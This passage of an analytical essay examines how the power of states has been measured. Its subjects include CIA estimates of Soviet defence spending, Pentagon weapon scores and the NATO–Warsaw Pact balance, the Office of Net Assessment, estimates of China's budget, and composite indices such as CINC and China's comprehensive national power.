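| Research and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Troops' pay, food and kit | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
| **Total** | **27.5** | **52.5** | **91%** |

Edward Proctor, who had doubted the missile forecasts 15 years earlier, explained to Congress on the CIA's behalf that Soviet arms factories were about half as efficient as the agency had believed, so the same weapons had used twice the resources. Business Week objected that halving efficiency only doubles the cost, but the estimate for weapons had nearly quadrupled. It suspected that the CIA had also underestimated the number or quality of the weapons. Soviet armoured vehicles that Israel captured in 1973, for instance, had costly protection against chemical and nuclear attack that the CIA had not known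 about. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* also reports that the head of the DIA thought the CIA was overemphasising Soviet inefficiency.

If the CIA had missed large numbers of weapons, its dollar estimates should have jumped too. They rose in early 1976, but by far less than the rouble estimate. That supports the CIA's view that most of the error came from its rouble prices.

The higher burden was evidence of both determination and strain, and people drew opposite conclusions from it. Hawks saw a country so determined to gain superiority that it would make its people poorer. Congressman Les Aspin thought Soviet leaders would now find it much harder to expand their forces "without pushing their people to the wall".

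The third controversy of 1976 was about Soviet intentions. George H. W. Bush, who had succeeded Colby, allowed a panel of outside experts to review the CIA's secret evidence and write a rival assessment of what Soviet leaders wanted. The panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and later known as Team B, concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA's analysts of concentrating on weapons and assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Some of Team B's reasoning recalled the missile gap. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new method of detecting submarines, and suggested that this lack of evidence might mean the system was already in secret use.

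| | Question | Answer in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar comparison | What would Soviet forces cost in the United States? | about a third more than American forces |
| Rouble revision | How much of Soviet output went on defence? | 11 to 13 per cent, up from about 6 |
| Team B | What did Soviet leaders want? | superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war |

None of the three answers showed that the CIA had discovered a force twice as large, built for aggression. Even Team B was arguing about motives, not the size of the Soviet budget. But the answers appeared within months of each other and seemed to reinforce one another, so a reader who already feared the Soviet Union could easily draw that conclusion from them together.

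### The slowdown after 1976

In January 1980 the CIA expected Soviet defence spending to keep growing at about the rate of the 1970s, which was 3 per cent a year in dollars or 4 to 5 per cent in roubles. By 1983 its analysts had concluded that growth had slowed sharply after 1976, mainly because Soviet purchases of weapons had almost stopped rising. The CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending 1973-82* (1984) put growth at about 6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1976 and less than 2 per cent a year from 1976 to 1982. The slowdown therefore began in about the year when the spending gap became an argument for a record American budget.

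The new estimate contradicted the Reagan administration's case for its build-up. Fred Kaplan reported in *Soviet arms budget stirs debate in US* (1983) that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had told Congress that Soviet spending had risen by 5 per cent every year for a decade. The DIA also denied that growth had slowed. In September the Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983) put the DIA's estimate of growth at 6 to 7 per cent a year. Proxmire thought the CIA more accurate because it had adjusted for inflation and the DIA had not.

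Others gradually accepted the lower figure. Ian Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* described a confidential NATO study of early 1984 that dated the slowdown to 1976 and found that American spending was now growing faster than Soviet spending. In March 1986 the DIA joined the CIA in telling Congress that Soviet spending had grown by 2 per cent a year since 1974, half the earlier rate. The two agencies put growth in weapons purchases at only 1 per cent a year for most of that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

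The CIA's finding that Soviet defence spending was growing more slowly had no obvious effect on policy. The administration kept asking for large increases, and when Congress began to hold the budget down in the middle of the decade, it was mainly worried about the federal deficit. Supporters of the build-up could cite a different estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *New Evidence of Moscow's Military Threat* (1983) used the DIA's finding that Soviet spending was still growing at 4 per cent a year. Supporters could also point to the level of spending instead of its growth. When a newspaper columnist wrote about the slowdown in November 1983, the CIA replied that Soviet defence still cost far more than American defence. That was correct in dollars, and a rival that buys the same number of tanks every year does keep getting stronger. But officials who had justified higher spending by citing rapid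 growth did not accept the slowdown as a reason to spend less.

### Whether the figures drove the build-up

American defence spending, adjusted for inflation, fell until 1976 and then began to rise. Becker attributes the change largely to concern about the Soviet build-up, which the CIA's estimates summarised. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said in 1978 that the size of the Soviet effort accounted "to a considerable extent" for the size and make-up of the American budget. Weinberger said more bluntly in 1983, "You've got to build your budget on the Russian budget."

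These statements show that officials found the comparison useful in public, but they are weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The Soviet Union was visibly deploying new missiles and ships in the same years, which would have alarmed Washington without any estimate of their cost. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 changed Carter's view of Soviet aims, and Reagan had promised a stronger military before he took office. It is difficult to name an American official who reversed position because of the dollar comparison, as McKenna had in 1909 after seeing new evidence about German shipbuilding.

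The figures probably had the most influence in 1976, when Congress was undecided and the Pentagon could offer it a single alarming ratio. By the 1980s the administration mainly used them to defend a decision it had already made. The best evidence for this is that it did not reconsider its budget in response to the slowdown in Soviet spending, as it would have if it had based the budget on that spending.

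Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later blamed a different CIA estimate, that of the Soviet economy. He argued that the agency had exaggerated its size for decades, and that in the 1980s America went into debt to arm itself against a country that was collapsing. Marc Trachtenberg (2014), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War*, shows that the CIA had been reporting slower Soviet growth since 1964 and in 1977 predicted a further slowdown. In 1984 it estimated that the Soviet economy had fallen since 1975 from 58 to 55 per cent of the size of the American one. Its figures may still have been too high, but Trachtenberg finds little support for the claim that they were three times too high. The United States therefore built up its forces while the CIA was reporting that the Soviet economy was falling behind.

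The comparison did not bring the two governments' views closer together. Soviet officials denounced Rumsfeld's briefings as part of a "hackneyed myth" about a Soviet threat, but they did not publish the accounts that could have corrected the CIA's figures. Only one side believed the comparison, and Blainey's theory gives no reason to expect such a figure to calm a rivalry.

### Pricing China's defence budget

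American analysts now disagree about Chinese military spending for much the same reasons. In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, Heritage Foundation analyst Wilson Beaver (2024) compares several estimates with the 2023 American defence budget of $858 billion.

| Source | China's budget | Share of the American budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, 2023 | $225 billion | 26% |
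| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | $290 billion | 34% |
| Peter Robertson, an economist | not given | 59% |
| Internal US government estimate, according to Senator Dan Sullivan | about $700 billion | 82% |
| Heritage Foundation, for 2017 | not given | 87% |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. According to a RAND study that Beaver cites, China's official budget leaves out paramilitary forces and purchases of foreign weapons. It probably also leaves out much military research. The rest of the disagreement is about prices, because the lowest figures convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate, which ignores how much more a yuan buys in China. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, points out the same error in estimates for Russia. At market rates, Russia seemed to spend about as much as Britain or France, yet it maintained over a million personnel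 and bought far more equipment.

The highest figures correct for this by valuing Chinese forces at something closer to American prices. Beaver puts China's 2021 personnel budget at $87 billion at market rates. He raises this to $356 billion, citing research which suggests that Chinese personnel earn about a quarter of what Americans do, after allowing for differences in skill. This adjustment adds $269 billion, more than China's entire official defence budget for 2023. It is reasonable to estimate what the United States would pay to employ the same people, but doing so repeats the bias of the 1970s comparisons, since China employs so many people partly because their wages are low.

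Beaver wants the government to rebuild the offices that analysed Soviet spending and to publish their results. Heritage has argued for larger American budgets since the Cold War, and a high estimate of Chinese spending supports that case, but publication would at least let outsiders check the prices. They could also price American forces at Chinese costs, as the CIA did only roughly with Soviet costs. That should be easier now because China trades with the rest of the world, its wages are public, and its factories can make much more of what the American military buys than Soviet factories could.

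## Net assessment and weighted weapon scores at the Pentagon

The CIA compared armies in dollars, but a weapon's price is a poor guide to how well it fights. In the 1970s the US Army tried to measure fighting value more directly by scoring each type of weapon and adding up the scores. A small Pentagon office that distrusted simple totals studied the strengths and weaknesses of each side separately. Both the Army and this office wanted to judge whether NATO could stop an invasion of West Germany by the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies without using nuclear weapons.

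### Scoring a division

The Army's Concepts Analysis Agency devised the scoring system in the early 1970s, according to the Dupuy Institute, which studies how to estimate combat power. The system uses a weapon effectiveness index (WEI) to compare a weapon with others of its type, and a weighted unit value (WUV) to set how much that type counts.

Lussier (1988) explained the method to Congress in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, written for the Congressional Budget Office. Army analysts gave one American tank, the M60A1, an index of 1 and rated other tanks against it for firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The improved M60A3 got 1.11 and the newer M1A1 got 1.34. The Army set the weights by pooling the opinions of military experts, who valued a tank at 94 points and a rifle at 3.7 in a defensive battle in Europe.

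division score = sum of (number of each weapon × its WEI × its WUV)

Analysts then divided a force's total score by that of an American armoured division, 130,458, to get its armoured division equivalents (ADEs). Lussier's simplified division has 150 M60A3 tanks and 150 M1s, and each M1 has an index of 1.31. Adjusted for quality, the 300 tanks count as 363 standard tanks.

| Type of weapon | Number | Adjusted for quality | Weight | Score |
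|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 690 | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Rifles and machine guns | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 95 | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air defence guns | 24 | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
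| **Total** | | | | **122,305** |

The division is therefore worth 122,305 ÷ 130,458, or 0.94 ADEs.

The personnel carriers, which carry soldiers to the battle, outscore all the artillery. Each extra weapon also counts as much as the first, so adding another 272 empty carriers to this division would raise its score to that of a full armoured division. For this reason, Lussier warns against using the scores alone to choose a division's mix of weapons.

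The ratings can also go out of date. In the 1980s the Soviet Union began fitting its tanks with reactive armour, boxes that explode outwards when a missile hits them. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst, said this could weaken 95 per cent of NATO's infantry antitank missiles, though the Army thought it could modify its missiles. Antitank weapons supply a fifth of the score in the table, and their score would stay the same until someone revised the ratings. Lussier was still relying mainly on ratings from 1979, the latest that were public.

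### From one division to the whole front

The scores were better than a simple count of divisions. A Soviet tank division had about 10,500 soldiers and an American heavy division more than 16,000, so a Soviet tank or motorised rifle division was worth only about 0.6 to 0.7 armoured division equivalents (ADEs). But the Warsaw Pact's lead also depended on which forces analysts included.

| What analysts counted | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
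|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, all Europe | 52,000 | 24,250 | 2.1 |
| Divisions, all Europe | 230 | 121 | 1.9 |
| Divisions, central region | 121 | 72 | 1.7 |
| ADEs, central region | 75 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Active ground troops, with France and Spain included and only the Pact's central forces | 2,292,000 | 2,385,000 | 0.96 |

The central region was the area around the border between the two Germanys, where most analysts expected the main attack. Only 40 of the Pact's 121 divisions were in East Germany or Czechoslovakia, while 42 of NATO's 72 were in or near West Germany. The rest would have to travel, and many Soviet divisions would first have to find and train most of their soldiers. Estimates of how long that would take ranged from just over two weeks to four months.

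Lussier therefore calculated the ratio of ADEs for the 90 days after the Pact began to mobilise, under three sets of assumptions.

| | Favourable to NATO | Middle | Less favourable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's delay in responding | none | 4 days | 7 days |
| France fights | yes | yes | no |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia fight | no | yes | yes |
| Least prepared Soviet divisions ready | by day 90 | by day 60 | by day 25 |
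| Pact's lead | never above 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 after day 15 | above 3.7 on day 2, then always above 1.7 |

Many experts believed that an attacker needed three or four times the defender's strength at the point of attack. They disagreed about how large a lead across the whole front would make that possible, but most put the highest overall ratio NATO could withstand between 1.2 and 2.0. By that standard, NATO was safe in the first case and in serious trouble in the last, while the middle case fell within the disputed range. The weapons had the same ratings in all three cases, so the difference came entirely from guesses about politics and timing.

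A total for the whole front also hid weak points, as Britain's two-power standard had done for the navy. Some allied units in northern Germany had fewer and poorer weapons, and the Pact's local lead there could exceed three to one even under the middle assumptions.

The score left out training, morale, leadership, supplies and all aircraft except the army's own helicopters. A division got the same score whether it was defending a river or an open plain. Lussier thought the omission of supplies and aircraft probably understated NATO's strength, because NATO spent more on support and most experts considered its aircraft and pilots better. If those advantages made each NATO division worth a fifth more than its score, the Pact's lead would fall from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1.

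Congress wanted the figures so that it could decide what to buy. Lussier found that spending either $48 billion on newer weapons for American units or $41 billion on one more division would lower the Pact's lead by 2 per cent. Weapons that attacked Soviet reinforcements far behind the front might lower it by 11 per cent for about $50 billion, but the Army had not yet tested them under realistic conditions. Ditches and other barriers along the German border would cost at most $5 billion and might lower the lead by 20 per cent in the crucial early days. The scoring method was particularly bad at measuring barriers because they have no firepower, so an official who looked only at weapon scores could easily have missed the cheapest improvement. West Germany also had political reasons not to fortify a border through the middle of the country.

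### The argument over whether NATO could hold

General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander, said in 1987 that the gap was widening every year. The Heritage Foundation's *The Conventional Arms Balance, Part 1* reported that the Soviet Union outnumbered the United States in almost every category of land power, but that the imbalance was less striking when both sides' European allies were included. Senator Carl Levin compared 13 factors in *Beyond the Bean Count* (1988) and found NATO equal or ahead in seven.

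Academics were also debating this in more technical terms. In *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982), the political scientist John Mearsheimer used a Pact lead of about 1.2 to 1 in ADEs for the forces already in place. He assumed that the Pact needed a three-to-one advantage for a breakthrough, and argued that it would struggle to reach that ratio if NATO mobilised promptly.

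Barry Posen also started from ADEs, but he thought a ratio was useful only as part of a model of the battle. He asked how many divisions NATO would need to hold the whole front while the Pact concentrated its attacks on a few sectors, and how quickly each side would lose vehicles. He gave NATO credit for its aircraft and its heavier spending on support. He found that NATO could prevent a breakthrough under assumptions he considered reasonable.

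Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution rejected the three-to-one rule altogether. His model followed the fighting day by day. Each side would tolerate a certain rate of loss, and a defender losing more than that would retreat, giving up territory to save its forces. The starting ratio affected the outcome but did not determine it. Epstein was also optimistic about NATO's chances. Lussier used Epstein's model as a second check because it included aircraft, although it too left out morale, training and support.

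In *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988), Eliot Cohen accused the optimists of choosing convenient assumptions. He thought they took too little account of Soviet military doctrine, surprise, and the chance that NATO's governments would hesitate or disagree. A Pact lead of only 1.2 to 1 did little to reassure him if Soviet commanders could choose when and where to attack.

These writers disagreed more about what would happen after the order to mobilise than about the number of tanks. Better data on weapons could not have settled that disagreement, and their models were never tested because the war never happened. Hogg (1993) complained in *Correlation of Forces* that the Army still had no standard, realistic way to compare opposing forces.

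### Marshall's separate studies

In 1973 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, agreed to create the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, according to an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). The office was meant to give the defence secretary an independent view of the military competition with the Soviet Union. It studied the current position and trends, each side's advantages, and the problems or opportunities that might follow. Andrew Marshall, its first director, ran it until 2015.

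In a letter and paper that the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) sent to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Marshall doubted that anyone could measure a military effort by adding up tanks, aircraft and men with "obvious value weights". The right weight for a tank depends on how a country organises, trains and deploys its forces. His office had therefore started studying training, maintenance and other qualities to try to go beyond analyses that "stop at counting men and equipment".

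Marshall considered the trends in the CIA's dollar comparison reliable, but he wanted to keep the size of the Soviet effort separate from the strain it put on Soviet society. In a total of Soviet forces, every extra division counts as a strength. Marshall also wanted to know what each division cost the Soviet Union, and whether the Soviet Union or the United States would find the competition harder to sustain.

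The CIA's past studies had put the cost of Soviet defence at 6 to 8 per cent of national output, but Marshall thought 10 to 20 per cent more likely. Soviet military research took the best scientists, and the government had put factories in costly places for security reasons. Tens of thousands of instructors gave young people military training that the defence budget did not cover. The armed forces also paid conscripts far less than their labour was worth, though the CIA tried to correct for that.

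The CIA's revised figure of May 1976 fell within Marshall's range, but the top of that range was twice the bottom. He also thought a better percentage would be only part of the answer. Soviet leaders' willingness to bear the cost depended on ideology, history and bureaucratic politics, and American analysts knew much less about these than about tanks.

### The Soviet Union's own scores

In a 1982 article, *A Program to Improve Analysis of Strategic Forces*, Marshall argued that an assessment of the nuclear balance should include the best available approximation of the Soviets' own assessment. The United States was trying to deter Soviet leaders, who would decide whether to attack based on their own view of the balance.

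Soviet planners had a scoring system for conventional forces. The CIA's *Combat Potentials of the Armament and Combat Equipment of the Ground Forces* (1980) is a translation of secret Soviet tables that rated Soviet and NATO weapons. In a 1977 commentary, CIA analysts inferred that the planners multiplied the number of each major weapon by its rating and added the results, much as the US Army did. A motorised rifle division with T-55 tanks scored 651.

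The Soviet system apparently gave mobility less weight than firepower or the ability to survive. It rated an old towed mortar at 0.74 and a new self-propelled one at 0.80. If the Pact had 120 towed mortars and NATO had 100 self-propelled ones, the Pact would lead 88.8 to 80 by Soviet ratings. An American analyst who valued mobility more might rate the new mortar at 1.0, which would put NATO ahead 100 to 88.8. American officials who relied on that figure would feel safe while Soviet planners thought they had the advantage.

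An index can therefore measure fighting power well and still be a bad predictor of what a rival will do. But even a poor Soviet index would help to predict Soviet decisions if Soviet leaders believed it.

A Soviet military text in the files of the CIA (1976) shows why planners wanted a single total. In its example, one side has twice as many tanks and the other has three times as much heavy artillery, among other differences, and nobody could tell which was stronger "without additional calculations". Marshall's separate studies would have left a Soviet planner with the same difficulty. But the tables show only how staff officers compared forces. They are weak evidence of how Soviet political leaders would have decided whether to go to war, particularly since Yarhi-Milo found that Western leaders often paid little attention to their own intelligence services' military counts.

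### Secret judgements and how to check them

Anyone who has the Army's weights can recalculate a division's score and object to a particular number. Secret studies that share no common formula are much harder to check. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes Marshall's office as "often secretive and sometimes opaque". Senator Charles Grassley, a longtime critic, called it "wasteful and ineffective" and said closing it would save more than $20 million a year, according to The Blaze, a conservative news site.

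Analysts who work without a formula can also exaggerate a threat. In 1975 Marshall listed four major biases in the estimates of Soviet defence, and correcting any of them would have made the Soviet effort look larger. He may have been right, but a reader without access to the evidence could not have told whether he had looked equally hard for reasons to lower the estimates.

Defenders of this kind of work can reply that using a formula doesn't guarantee openness. By 1988 the Pentagon's newer force comparisons either used different methods or were secret, which is why Lussier had to use the 1979 ratings. Even when a precise ratio is published, readers may not see its most important assumptions, such as when France would join the war. Marshall gave a congressional committee his reasons along with his estimate, so its staff could at least question them. Outside experts with security clearances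 could do the same for other studies, and the government could publish the assumptions even if it kept the sources secret.

Analysts outside government still have this problem. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Threats to U.S. Vital Interests* (2024) criticises *The Military Balance*, the best-known public survey of armed forces, for mainly counting hardware. It also considers the intelligence agencies' public threat assessment of little use because the agencies keep their most sensitive judgements secret. Heritage rates each rival's behaviour from "benign" to "hostile" and its capability from "marginal" to "formidable". Separating the two is sensible, but readers still have to trust Heritage's judgement about where each country belongs.

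### The office since March 2025

On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned its employees and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its priorities, Bertuca reported the same day in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025).

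The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, it returned with a smaller budget. The Pentagon's official list of senior posts, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), does not mention the restoration. As of July 2026 it still recorded that Hegseth had abolished both the office and the post of director, whose holder had been a principal adviser to the secretary. These accounts could both be true if the office came back at a lower rank and its head is no longer a principal adviser, which seems the most likely situation in late 2026.

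*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the closure would make miscalculation and escalation between the United States and China more likely. In the CNAS essay, Andrew Krepinevich, a former staff member of the office, also urged the government to reconsider. Their concern is reasonable, since an office that looks decades ahead can raise problems that other officials are too busy to study. But the warning assumes that defence secretaries acted on what the office told them, which is hard to establish because of the office's secrecy.

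### What a net assessment of military AI would measure

Public research on military AI often has to rely on records of what governments buy. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The contracts showed what the armed forces wanted, including autonomous vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence, but not how well the equipment worked or how it would perform against American forces. The study could therefore inform a net assessment but not replace one.

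Suppose the United States and China both have AI that finds ships in satellite images. A benchmark might show that the American model identifies 95 per cent of the ships and the Chinese model 90 per cent. In a net assessment, analysts would examine how both figures change when the other side uses decoys, and whether the results reach a missile crew before the ship has moved. If Chinese commanders receive a usable location in five minutes and American commanders in thirty, China's force could be more dangerous despite its model's lower score.

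Analysts would also need to know which measures Chinese commanders trust. They might be more willing to fight if they believed their AI could find American ships, even if they were wrong. CAISI's estimate of China's lag covers the general ability of publicly available models, but a commander's confidence may depend on a secret system, its operators and how it performed in the last exercise.

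## Rankings of whole countries by power and technology

A proper net assessment needs secret information and a staff to study it, so people outside government usually compare China with the United States using public statistics. Since the 1960s, scholars, think tanks and Chinese research institutes have combined such statistics into rankings of whole countries. The rankings differ on which country is ahead, and their dates for when China caught up are decades apart. These differences matter to anyone who thinks the moment of overtaking is dangerous.

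### The Composite Index of National Capability

According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter for students of conflict, it is hard to find a study in the field that doesn't use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). A group led by the American political scientist J. David Singer devised it to compare states across long periods. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the current version of the data, covers 1816 to 2022. It has two components each for population, industry and armed forces. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total:

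CINC = (population share + urban population share + iron and steel share + energy share + military spending share + military personnel share) ÷ 6

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the example of a state with shares of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7.6 per cent. The average is 3.1 per cent, so the state scores 0.031. When a figure is missing, the project averages the rest, so without the 7.6 per cent the same state would score 0.022. About one in six of the yearly scores up to 2012 lacks at least one component.

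Singer's group wanted indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as in the present, which ruled out aircraft and computers. Steel was a sensible choice for the age of railways and battleships, but it is also the main reason CINC puts China first. In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, a Chinese lead of about 0.056. China made about 36 per cent of the world's steel that year and the United States about 7 per cent. Steel is one of six equally weighted indicators, so this difference contributed 0.048, most of China's lead. Total population contributed another 0.026. Military spending strongly favoured the United States, but CINC gives it no more weight than steel, even though much of China's steel went into apartment blocks.

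Small changes in the data can also change the scores a lot. When the Correlates of War Project corrected a typing error in Russia's military personnel for 2000, from 15.2 million to 1.004 million, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The project has also changed its measure of urban population, which included cities of at least 100,000 people up to 2001 but only those of at least 300,000 from 2002.

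The Correlates of War Project acknowledges that its index leaves out the quality of governments and generals. It also leaves out geography, because the value of a coastline or a mountain range depends on the opponent. The researchers wanted to record what scholars agreed were the main material capabilities, not to produce the best predictor of success in a crisis or a war.

### Testing CINC against real disputes

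Many scholars have used CINC as such a predictor anyway. They usually turn two countries' scores into a capability ratio:

capability ratio = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

For China against the United States in 2007, the ratio is 0.199 ÷ 0.341, or 0.58. Anyone who read it as China's chance of winning a confrontation would have considered China the favourite.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the CINC ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats to wars, and found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning on the underlying data to work out from past disputes how the components combine. The resulting score, which estimates each side's chance of prevailing, predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio. Since both measures use the same data, much of the ratio's weakness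 comes from the way CINC adds up the components. Because the new score is based on past disputes, it may miss whatever a new technology changes.

A better measure can also reverse a finding about the causes of war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their score and, contrary to the original, found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from existing arrangements was much stronger than the other. This fits Fearon's bargaining theory, since a strong state that holds little of what is in dispute has the most to gain by demanding more. Carroll and Kenkel also repeated 18 other studies that had used the old measure, and the new score fitted the data better in most of them.

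*The Balance of Power and War* uses CINC to test two older theories. The first is that equal power keeps the peace. The second, power transition theory, is that war becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches the strength of the leading state. The chapter's first test, which covers every pair of states from 1816 to 2014, finds that the stronger side starts more confrontations. This seems to support the first theory. The second test looks only at whether the two states fight, and finds that unequal pairs fight less, which seems to support the second theory.

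Both results could be true if unequal states seldom fight and the stronger one usually starts the fight when they do. In any case, the effect of relative power is small. By the first test's estimates, doubling a state's power relative to another raises the odds that it starts a confrontation in a given year by about 6 per cent. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23, so whether two states are neighbours is a much better guide to where the next war will start than their CINC scores.

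### Subtracting the costs of a large population

In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects to CINC and GDP because both count a country's resources without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and look after its people. A contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, in which other scholars discussed the book version of the argument, explains that the usual measures therefore overrate poor, populous countries such as China and India. Beckley gives the historical example of 19th-century China, which had the world's largest economy when it lost wars to much smaller Britain.

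Beckley wants to measure net resources, what is left after these costs. Few countries publish accounts that would allow this, so he uses a rough substitute:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per head

In 2024 the United States produced about $29 trillion, or $86,000 per person, and China about $19 trillion, or $13,000 per person. America's GDP was about one and a half times China's, but its score on this measure was about ten times as high. Adjusted for its lower prices, China's economy was about 30 per cent larger than America's, but the United States still scored more than twice as high.

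The formula is the same as GDP squared divided by population, so at a given GDP, every extra person lowers a country's measured power. If half of the people emigrated and output stayed the same, measured power would double. This goes too far for a country that may need soldiers or engineers. But Beckley is right that CINC overstates the power of populous countries, because it counts people twice and deducts nothing for the resources needed to support them.

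A gentler version, called surplus domestic product, subtracts only what people need to survive, about $3 a day per person. That removes more than half of GDP in a country with an average income of $2,000 a year, but only about 7 per cent at $15,000, so the adjustment matters much less for China today than it did in 1980. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, doubt that poverty weakens a state even this much, because North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam and mobilised its people very effectively. They prefer to multiply GDP by a measure of how well a government raises taxes and how long its people live. A tax cut could therefore reduce the United States' measured power even if its armed forces stayed the same.

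The choice of measure changes the date at which China caught up.

| Measure | When China caught up with the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC | 1995 |
| GDP, allowing for lower Chinese prices | about 2015 |
| GDP minus subsistence | about 2015 |
| GDP weighted by taxation and life expectancy | near parity in about 2019 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | not by 2024 |
| GDP × GDP per head | not by 2024 |

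If power transition theory is correct, these dates mark the dangerous years. The danger began in 1995 by CINC, though hardly anyone noticed at the time. It is still far off by Beckley's measure, and an American government that accepted that measure would have little reason to consider preventive action.

Fisunoglu and colleagues reject 1995, CINC's date for China overtaking America, because few people would agree with it. They also think CINC grossly exaggerated Soviet strength before 1990, because the Soviet Union put so much of its economy into its armed forces. Both criticisms seem right, but they judge the index by whether it agrees with what experts already believe, which Kitchen calls "smell test" verification. A government can't learn much from an index that has to pass this test, and the index will tend to be wrong in the same cases as the experts.

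Other scholars have tried to measure armed forces alone. The political scientist Phil Arena proposed a measure based on military spending and adjusted for the quality of forces, which put the United States well ahead of China. Commenting on another scholar's post about it on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Jeff Colgan called military spending figures "pretty awful", because governments have reasons to exaggerate them in some years and hide them in others. Arena answered that he wouldn't trust any conclusion that a 20 per cent error could overturn. Mark Souva's *Material Military Power* (2023) scores every country's armed forces from 1865 to 2019. A measure like this is better suited than CINC to a war that starts next month, but less useful for a long war, in which steel and population would matter again.

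### China's scores of comprehensive national power

Chinese researchers began to build their own indices of what they called comprehensive national power in the 1980s. They borrowed from Western work, including Singer's and a formula by Ray Cline, a former CIA official. The formula added up a country's size, economy and armed forces, then multiplied the total by a score for its strategy and national will.

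The idea soon became part of official language. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told officials to judge economic reforms partly by whether they increased the country's comprehensive national power. He used the term as a policy goal and didn't need a number for it, but institutes later calculated several different scores because they weighted its components differently.

Michael Pillsbury, an American defence analyst, described the rival methods in *China Debates the Future Security Environment* (2000). The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, used 64 indicators in eight groups. It gave domestic economic activity a weight of 28 per cent, science and technology 15 per cent and armed forces only 10 per cent. The armed forces' Academy of Military Science had its own formula. The economist Hu Angang and his colleague Men Honghua, at Tsinghua University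 in Beijing, added up China's shares of world resources. Like CINC, this method favours large countries.

| Who calculated the score | China's rank | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Men, for 1998 | second | about a third |
| CASS, published in 2006 | sixth | 59 points to 91 |
| CASS, published in late 2009 | seventh | behind |
| Hu, for 2016 | first | 1.36 times as strong |

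In 2018, during a trade war, Tsinghua alumni petitioned the university to dismiss Hu over the last claim. They complained that his figures could mislead the government and the public, and would make other countries wary of China. The alumni had a good point about the security dilemma, because a flattering score, even a wrong one, can alarm foreign readers as much as it pleases readers at home.

### Whether a better score made China more assertive

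China's behaviour abroad seemed to change after the financial crisis of 2008. Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship in March 2009, and in 2010 China had a bitter dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi argues that Chinese leaders adopted a bolder strategy because the crisis convinced them that the American lead was shrinking. Deng had advised keeping a low profile while getting some things done. In July 2009 President Hu Jintao told China's diplomats to keep the low profile but get things done "actively".

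Chinese leaders saw China's GDP at market exchange rates rise from about 25 per cent of America's in 2007 to about 40 per cent in 2010, when China also overtook Japan.

CASS's composite index ranked China sixth in 2006 and seventh in 2009. CASS may have changed its method between the two rankings, and a country's rank can fall while its score rises, but an official would not have found proof in these rankings that China's moment had come. Doshi's evidence comes mostly from speeches and party documents, in which leaders speak of the "international balance of power" as a broad judgement about world events and don't cite a calculated score.

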